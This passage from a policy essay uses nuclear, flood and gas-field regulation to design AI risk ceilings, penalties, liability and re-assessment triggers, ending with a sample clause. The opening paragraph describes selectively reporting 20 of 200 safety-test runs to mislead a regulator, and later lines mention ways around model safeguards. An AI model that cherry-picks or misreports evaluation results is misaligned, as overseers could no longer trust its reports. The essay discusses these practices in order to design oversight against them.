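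An inspector who recalculated the average of the 20 waves would have found that the chosen wave was the closest to it. The deception was in how the waves were selected, so the inspector would have needed a record of every simulation, including the discarded ones. An AI developer could do the same by running a safety test 200 times and reporting only 20 of the runs. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the test questions itself and requiring an automatic log of every run. It would also need a way for employees to report problems directly, since an informant exposed the deception at Hamaoka after a decade of expert review had missed it.

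Data can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, writes that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an 11-month gap in its bioweapon filters and downgraded a February verdict. An assessor who assumed that the filters covered all use of the models would have underestimated the risk, even if the rest of the analysis was careful.

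The Hamaoka reactors stayed off throughout the review, so the false data never exposed people living nearby to a running reactor with inadequate protection. Frontier models, by contrast, are already in use while outsiders examine the arguments for their safety.

### Licences, stop orders and fines

Refusing a licence is the strongest sanction because it takes effect before any harm occurs, and the company bears the cost of delay. That cost also gives the company a motive to cheat, as at Hamaoka. An AI licence required only for public release would come too late to prevent harm inside the company, so licensing would have to cover training and internal use as well.

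A stop order works only if the regulator notices the danger in time and the developer still controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, but once it has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot retrieve every copy.

Fines are easier to impose but can be too small to matter. The table compares several sums with the income of a company that takes in $50 billion a year:

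| Payment | Amount | Time to take in that much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine per violation, California | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| Maximum fine for repeat violations, New York | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Fine per day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, proposed federal bill | $20 million | 3.5 hours |
| Maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, EU | 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue, here $1.5 billion | 11 days |

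If a safety problem would delay a new model by a month and cost the company $1 billion in sales, a $1 million fine gives the company almost no financial reason to wait. The European fine could change the decision, provided the company expected to be caught.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so a court doesn't need to know how likely the harm was beforehand. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a model bill based on this principle. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for a catastrophe even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

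Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost. A developer that released its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. It could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

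The main weakness of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. The company would therefore lose money by spending $3 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though society would benefit overall. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

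Nuclear law has dealt with this problem since the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires the operator of a large reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies' liability ends and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims. The shared fund gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, and a similar fund could do the same for AI developers. But the limit means taxpayers or victims bear the cost of the worst accidents.

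Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of Fukushima Daiichi could not pay the compensation without help. The law required insurance or similar cover of 120 billion yen per site. Compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to finance the payments and take control of the company.

Compulsory insurance would at least make AI developers pay something for risk before a disaster. An insurer could also demand inspections and charge more for a poorly protected model. But it would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster, and it would cover losses only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $16 billion, a disaster that killed a million people would cost the insurer no more than one that did $16 billion in damage. The premium would therefore mostly reflect smaller, more likely accidents. Liability and insurance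 are useful for those accidents, but they can't replace a rule that prevents an irreversible disaster.

### California and the EU so far

Neither California nor the EU has a numerical ceiling to enforce, so their record shows only how regulators handle easier duties. In California, only the attorney general can ask a court to impose the law's penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. An attorney general will find it hard to prove a violation if a company can dispute what its own framework means.

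In their November Carnegie report on the law, Ziosi and a dozen colleagues still treat basic matters as California's to decide, including how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

In the EU, developers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For the first year, its AI Office promised to work with companies that had signed the code of practice and not to treat incomplete compliance as a breach. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw one and impose fines. These powers would be enough to enforce a ceiling if the EU adopted one. But by December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months, and it was not yet clear whether it would order the withdrawal of a popular model over a disputed risk estimate.

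### A ceiling that most models exceed

Some supporters of a ceiling might accept that no frontier model could meet it at first. Most Dutch dike segments failed their first assessment under the current standards, but the ceiling still helped the government decide which dikes to reinforce first and how much money it needed. A regulator could similarly use an AI ceiling to identify the models that exceeded it by the most and make their developers spend more on safety.

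This could work for harms that a society can survive and repair, such as cyberattacks on hospitals. The regulator could rank models even if its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, and each attack would help correct those estimates.

When the risk is extinction, giving developers time to comply is itself dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent per year, in line with Evan Hubinger's estimate, and the law gives developers 25 years to bring it down steadily to a ceiling of 1 in a million per year. The risk would average about 0.5 percent per year, which adds up to a 12 percent chance of extinction before the deadline. At the ceiling, the same total risk would take more than 120,000 years to accumulate.

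The Dutch also have to keep using a weak dike until they repair it, whereas a developer can switch off a model that exceeds the ceiling or decline to train a stronger one. People would lose the model's benefits, and a rival abroad might carry on, but neither is comparable to the flood that removing a dike could cause. A legislature could therefore give developers time to comply with limits on repairable harm, but require them to meet a limit on extinction risk before they train the next model.

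## Do duties to revise work, and what would one require of AI?

A model can meet a ceiling at release and exceed it a month later because somebody discovers a new way to misuse the model or a mistake in the original estimate. A ceiling therefore needs a duty to revise. Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands have each tried some form of this duty, and the results depended largely on the consequences for an operator or parliament that did nothing.

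### Germany: reconsidering the law

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that can produce more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament had to set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology.

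In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld the act. The judges accepted a "residual risk", meaning a probability of damage that nobody can rule out with absolute certainty. That probability had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it had to be. Parliament did not have to put a number on it. The judges thought rigid rules "would be regression at the expense of safety", because the authorities could adjust safety measures to new science better than parliament could.

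The court also held that parliament may have a constitutional duty to re-examine a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. But the court set no interval or deadline, and it left politicians to judge whether the feared dangers had become likely enough to act on.

The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never ran. According to *The Fast Breeder SNR 300*, a history of the project, the party that governed the state of North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to abandon nuclear power, so the plant could not get an operating permit. The project ended in March 1991 without any new estimate of the residual risk.

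After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's parliament reversed its 2010 decision to extend the working lives of the country's reactors and set a closing date for each one. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) ruled that parliament could use the accident as a reason to speed up the phase-out, even without new findings about the danger. But it objected that the law kept two of the companies from using substantial parts of the electricity allowances they had been promised. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

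A duty like this gives legal support to a parliament that wants to act. Citizens would struggle to use it against one that doesn't.

### Japan: deadlines and shutdowns

Before Fukushima, Japanese law did not require existing reactors to meet new safety requirements. Parliament changed this in 2012, and the first requirements took effect in July 2013. No reactor could restart until the new Nuclear Regulation Authority found that it complied. The Authority does not have to show that an upgrade is worth the cost, as the American regulator does under its backfit rule. Japan had 54 power reactors before the accident, and by early 2026 operators had restarted about 15 of them.

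The regulator has kept adding requirements, each with its own deadline. Yamanaka (2019), in *Application of back-fitting rules*, explains that its commissioners consider mainly how dangerous a delay would be, and then how long the work will take. The results vary a great deal:

| New requirement | What prompted it | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the loss of one phase of the outside power supply | A fault at an American plant in 2012 | None |
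| Keep generators and cooling working in heavy volcanic ash | A public comment on another plant's safety review, then a research report | About 1 year |
| Stop radioactive water from sloshing out into uncontrolled areas | An earthquake at the Fukushima Daini plant in 2016 | 1 year |
| Prevent explosions and fires in electrical switchboards | Incidents and research in several countries | 2 to 4 years |
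| Bring fire sensors up to the standard of the fire safety law | An inspection | About 5 years |

The strictest deadline was also the easiest to impose, because no Japanese power reactor was running when the regulator set it in July 2014. Yamanaka, then a commissioner, defends the grace periods. He says that without them, every new requirement would mean stopping reactors until the work was finished, which would make discussions "rigid". A regulator in that position might well hesitate to admit that its old rules were inadequate. But a grace period also means that people live with a known weakness until it ends.

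If an operator misses a deadline, the regulator can order it to suspend operation. This power mattered most for a requirement to build backup facilities that could limit a release of radioactivity after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate plane crash. The deadline was originally July 2018, but the regulator changed it to five years after the approval of each reactor's main construction plan, because the backup facility's design depended on that plan. By the end of March 2019, 13 reactors had approved plans and none had a finished backup facility.

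The operators asked for more time, and the regulator refused. Kyushu Electric had to shut down one reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 and the other in May. Both restarted before the end of the year, once their facilities were ready.

The regulator has since extended the deadlines a second time. The industry association JAIF reports that unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, now has until April 2031 instead of September 2029. The change covers only plants that have not yet reached their deadline, so unit 7, whose deadline passed in October 2025, gets no extension.

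Judges can also stop a reactor, and they have disagreed about when to. In March 2016 a court in Otsu halted two reactors at Takahama, although the regulator had found they met the new requirements. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped a reactor at Ikata because of a volcano about 130 kilometres away, then let it restart the following year. In December 2020 a court in Osaka ruled that the regulator had wrongly approved two reactors at Ohi. The regulator had used a formula that gives the average strength of the earthquakes a fault can produce, without considering whether to add a margin for stronger ones. The ruling did not take effect while the government appealed.

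Lawsuits let residents challenge an estimate that the regulator and the operator both accept. They also make it hard for an operator to know whether an approved reactor will be allowed to run.

A 2023 law reduces what operators lose when court rulings or new safety requirements keep a reactor shut down. JAIF explains that this time no longer counts towards the reactor's maximum operating life of 60 years, so the operator still loses income during the shutdown but can run the reactor for longer afterwards. According to the industry ministry, METI, the law also requires a review of ageing equipment at least every ten years once a reactor is 30 years old.

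Japan's reactors now have protection they lacked in 2011. With so few running, and serious accidents so rare, the accident record can't show how much safer they are.

### Switzerland: a rule that changed during the lawsuit

Swiss law limits the radiation dose that a nuclear accident may cause, and the limit depends on how rare the accident is. The limit was 1 millisievert for accidents expected once every 100 to 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for those expected once every 10,000 to a million years. The regulations were unclear about which limit applied to an earthquake expected exactly once every 10,000 years.

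After Fukushima, the Swiss nuclear inspectorate asked the operator of the two Beznau reactors to show that they could withstand such an earthquake. In July 2012 it accepted the operator's calculations, applying a dose limit of 100 millisieverts. In 2015 nearby residents argued that the limit should have been 1 millisievert. In their later appeal, they cited calculated doses of up to 78 millisieverts. They also wanted proof that the plant could withstand the much stronger earthquake expected once in a million years.

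While the case was in court, the government rewrote the rules. The new version, in force since February 2019, sets a limit of 1 millisievert for an earthquake expected once in 1,000 years and 100 millisieverts for one expected once in 10,000 years. The old wording appeared to require a plant to close immediately if it exceeded either limit, but the new version requires this only if it exceeds 100 millisieverts.

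The federal energy office defended the change in its explanatory report, Bundesamt für Energie's *Teilrevision der Kernenergieverordnung, Teilrevision der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung und Teilrevision der Ausserbetriebnahmeverordnung* (2018). It said that the government was only clarifying what it had always meant, and that every Swiss plant would have to close if the residents were right. It also pointed out that the calculations are very cautious because they assume a person who stays at the most exposed spot, possibly right by the plant's fence, and eats only food from there. The federal radiation protection commission had proposed a limit of 20 to 50 millisieverts for the rarer earthquake, but the energy office replied that this went beyond a clarification. The 78-millisievert dose that the residents cited would have met the government's limit but not the commission's.

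Greenpeace (2018) called the procedure a scandal because the government was changing the provisions the court had to interpret. Ackermann and Zumofen (2025), in *Sélection d'articles sur la politique suisse*, list the episode under the name "Lex Beznau", meaning a law made for one plant.

In March 2021, the Federal Supreme Court applied the old rules and accepted the limit of 100 millisieverts for the 10,000-year earthquake (Bundesgericht, *2C_206/2019*, 2021). But it held that the inspectorate should also have demanded proof that the plant would stay below 1 millisievert in a more frequent earthquake. A plant that stays below 100 millisieverts in a severe earthquake might still exceed 1 millisievert in a weaker one. The court ordered the inspectorate to obtain that proof unless later reviews had made it unnecessary. It left open whether the new rules were lawful.

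The court did not order a shutdown, because nobody had shown that Beznau exceeded the lower limit. The evidence was missing partly because the inspectorate had never asked for the calculation, and the operator benefited. An AI law that lets a developer keep running a model until somebody proves it dangerous would have the same weakness.

Swiss operators were separately revising the earthquake estimates at the same time. They began a detailed study in 2001 and started refining it in 2008, and the inspectorate adopted the results in 2016. Operators then had to submit three sets of new safety proofs by deadlines between 2018 and 2020. ENSI's *Leibstadt and Beznau nuclear power plants can withstand infrequent severe earthquakes* (2024), published nine years after the residents complained, reports that Beznau meets both dose limits under the new estimates, although the inspectorate still saw a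 need for some improvements.

Even the first proof was partly wrong. Axpo's *High earthquake protection of Beznau NPP confirmed* reports that in 2020 the operator found an assembly fault in two emergency diesel generators. Because of the fault, in April and May 2012 the plant had not fully met the requirements for the 10,000-year earthquake. Two additional generators restored compliance that June, while the fault was still undiscovered.

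The court's reading supports the government on the main limit. But while the operator's compliance with the lower limit was in dispute, the government removed a consequence of exceeding it. Even if the change was sensible, it would have been more convincing if the government had made it after the case was over.

### Groningen: one limit and a changing list of houses

Extracting gas from the Groningen field, in the north of the Netherlands, causes small earthquakes close to the surface. Builders had not designed the houses there to withstand earthquakes. The strongest, in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. The mining regulator advised the government in January 2013 to cut production as quickly as possible, but production rose that year.

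The government later adopted a limit on individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, the same as for floods. The *Technical Addendum to the Winningsplan Groningen 2016* (2016), part of the gas company's production plan, describes how to apply the limit. Analysts estimate the risk for each building and give high priority to buildings where it exceeds 1 in 10,000.

The estimate comes from a chain of models. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of severe shaking, a 1 in 50 chance of collapsing if that happens, and a 1 in 2 chance of killing an occupant if it collapses. The individual risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year. If new tests show that such houses collapse half as often as engineers had thought, the estimated risk falls to 1 in 200,000 and the house, though physically unchanged, no longer needs strengthening.

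This happened on a large scale, with early estimates of the total cost ranging from 6.5 billion to 30 billion euros, according to NL Times. In 2018 the government decided to end gas production by 2030, which reduced the expected number of earthquakes. DutchNews.nl's *Fewer Groningen homes at risk of earthquake damage* (2018) reports that a recount then found about 1,500 homes that still needed strengthening and another 5,700 that were high-risk but within the safety limit. A further 2,200 were no longer at risk, but their owners could still have the work done because they had already been told to expect it.

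DutchNews.nl's *NAM director calls for rethink on Groningen earthquake damage* (2021) reports that the director of the gas company, NAM, said only 50 homes needed strengthening to meet the latest standards, not the 26,000 on the official list. Inspectors had visited only half of the 26,000, and builders had strengthened 2,000. NAM had developed the original risk model and had to pay for the work, so residents had good reason to distrust its low figure even if it was correct. The national research institute TNO has since taken over the modelling.

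Progress remained slow. Builders strengthened just over 1,000 homes in the year to April 2023, according to DutchNews.nl's *Work to quake-proof Groningen houses needs to speed up* (2023). The regulator said builders would have to work three times as fast to finish by 2028.

Regular gas production ended in October 2023. Stopping it reduced the danger to every house at once, while strengthening had to be done one house at a time and started over whenever the list changed. Earthquakes will continue for years because the pressure underground is still evening out, so some houses still need the work. The limit on individual risk would have protected people much sooner if exceeding it had automatically reduced production.

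### Intervals and triggers for AI

Dutch dike managers re-estimate their risk at least every 12 years. An AI developer that replaces its model every six months would go through 24 models in that time. Even with the yearly reviews in the new American AI laws, a model could be released and replaced between reviews. A developer would need a new estimate before each release and every few months while the model is in use.

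A fixed interval catches gradual changes. If the number of people capable of misusing a model grows by 5 percent a month, no single month looks alarming, but after a year there are 80 percent more of them. For sudden changes, a law could list the findings that require a new estimate immediately:

- A test shows that a model has an ability that the last estimate assumed it lacked.
- Somebody finds a reliable way around its safeguards.
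- New software or training methods let people do much more with the same model.
- A serious accident or near miss involves the model, or a similar one from another company.
- Somebody steals or publishes the weights.
- The data behind the last estimate turn out to be wrong.

Japan introduced new requirements after a fault in another country and after a comment from a member of the public, which supports a broad list. The faulty generators at Beznau are a reason to include mistakes in old data. Outsiders should be able to report a finding, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons if it decides not to act. If developers decided which findings were important enough, they would have a reason to ignore the ones that would be expensive to act on.

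### Who estimates, who pays and when a ceiling may change

The operators at Groningen and Beznau produced the estimates that determined how much they would have to spend. For AI, a regulator could instead appoint the assessors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The developers would still have to supply most of the information, but none could choose or dismiss its own assessor.

Each developer should normally pay to fix its own models. Otherwise, it could profit from releasing a risky model and leave the public to pay for making it safe. The German case suggests an exception for companies that relied on a specific promise from the state. A government can largely avoid such cases by not promising that a model may stay on the market for a fixed period. Japan's method of adding lost time to a reactor's life would do little for an AI developer, because a model that returns after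 a year's suspension may be obsolete.

A government should be able to loosen an AI ceiling as well as tighten it, as with the Dutch dike standards, because the ceiling could turn out to be stricter than necessary. But a government might also loosen the ceiling to rescue a company that has just broken it. A partial solution, following Japan's treatment of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, is to apply a looser rule only to operators that have not yet missed their deadline.

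If the estimated probability of catastrophe falls while the legal ceiling stays the same, a law could make developers wait for a second, independent estimate before they remove any safeguards. Waiting would have been expensive in Groningen, where reinforcing a building unnecessarily could cost as much as a small house, but keeping an unnecessary filter on a chatbot for another month costs much less.

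### Upgrading a model after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch it, restrict it or withdraw it. A patch changes the model or the filters around it, for example by training the model to refuse a type of question. The patch reaches every user at once, whereas airlines have to repair aircraft one by one. But it can introduce new faults, so the developer has to test the model again.

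A restriction limits who can use the model or what they can use it for. For instance, the developer could let only verified laboratories ask detailed questions about viruses. Adding a restriction takes less time than retraining, and an inspector can check it by trying to use the model as an ordinary customer.

Withdrawing a model is the most reliable way to remove the danger it poses, but it also affects every hospital and business that depends on the model. A law could require developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement. Customers would then lose some quality but not the whole service, and a regulator would be less reluctant to order a withdrawal.

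None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. The only remaining option is to make society less vulnerable, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines, much as the Dutch strengthen houses against earthquakes they can no longer prevent. The assessment before release therefore has to cover what the model could do after people modify it. Assessors would need to remove its safeguards and train it for dangerous tasks, using roughly the resources an attacker might have.

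### A sample clause

The following clause covers one harm that a society could survive. The numbers are only for illustration.

1. Ceiling: The frontier models in use must not together add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people.
2. Trigger: Independent assessors estimate the added probability every six months, and within 14 days of any finding on the legal list.
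3. Deadline: If the estimate exceeds the ceiling, every developer whose model has the ability responsible must restrict that ability within 7 days. Within another 60 days, it must show that permanent safeguards bring the estimate down to the ceiling or below.
4. Default: A developer that misses either deadline must withdraw the model until the assessors confirm that it complies. No later change to the ceiling or the deadlines excuses a breach they have already found.

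The biosecurity experts' 2025 forecast provides a realistic test case. It rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent per year for AI that could match a top team of virologists. Suppose that on 1 March a test shows an AI has this ability. By 15 March, the assessors report that AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or about 1 in 83, which is 12 times the ceiling. Developers would then have to restrict the ability by 22 March.

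If the restriction works completely, the higher risk lasts for 21 days and adds about 0.07 percent to the chance of an epidemic, which is around 70 percent of what the ceiling allows in a year. With a grace period of five years, like the one for Japan's anti-terrorism facilities, the added chance would be about 6 percent. Without the list of findings, the assessors might not have looked for another six months, and by then AI would have added as much risk as the ceiling allows in six years.

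The permanent safeguards are harder to put in place. With the strong safeguards in the forecast, AI would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, exactly the amount the ceiling allows. But only governments can impose one of those safeguards, the mandatory screening of DNA orders. Until they required it, developers would have to keep the ability restricted, and honest virologists would lose a useful tool.

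A false alarm could also trigger the clause. The estimate might rise fivefold only because the assessors had replaced some sceptical experts with more worried ones. The assessors should therefore have to name the finding that changed the estimate and put it to the original experts as well. If the rise turned out to be a mistake, the developers could restore full access within a day.

A fivefold rise from a lower starting point, such as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, might have no effect, because the risk from AI would still be under the ceiling. Another fivefold rise would take it well over. With a signal value of 1 in 3,000, modelled on the Dutch one, developers would have to prepare their safeguards after the first rise.

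The deadline and the default would achieve almost nothing for published weights. A legislature could instead allow publication only if a model's share of the risk was below a fifth of the ceiling, so that the share could later rise fivefold without exceeding it. That safety margin would have been too small for the virology forecast, in which the total risk rose fivefold because the part due to AI went from almost nothing to 12 times the ceiling.
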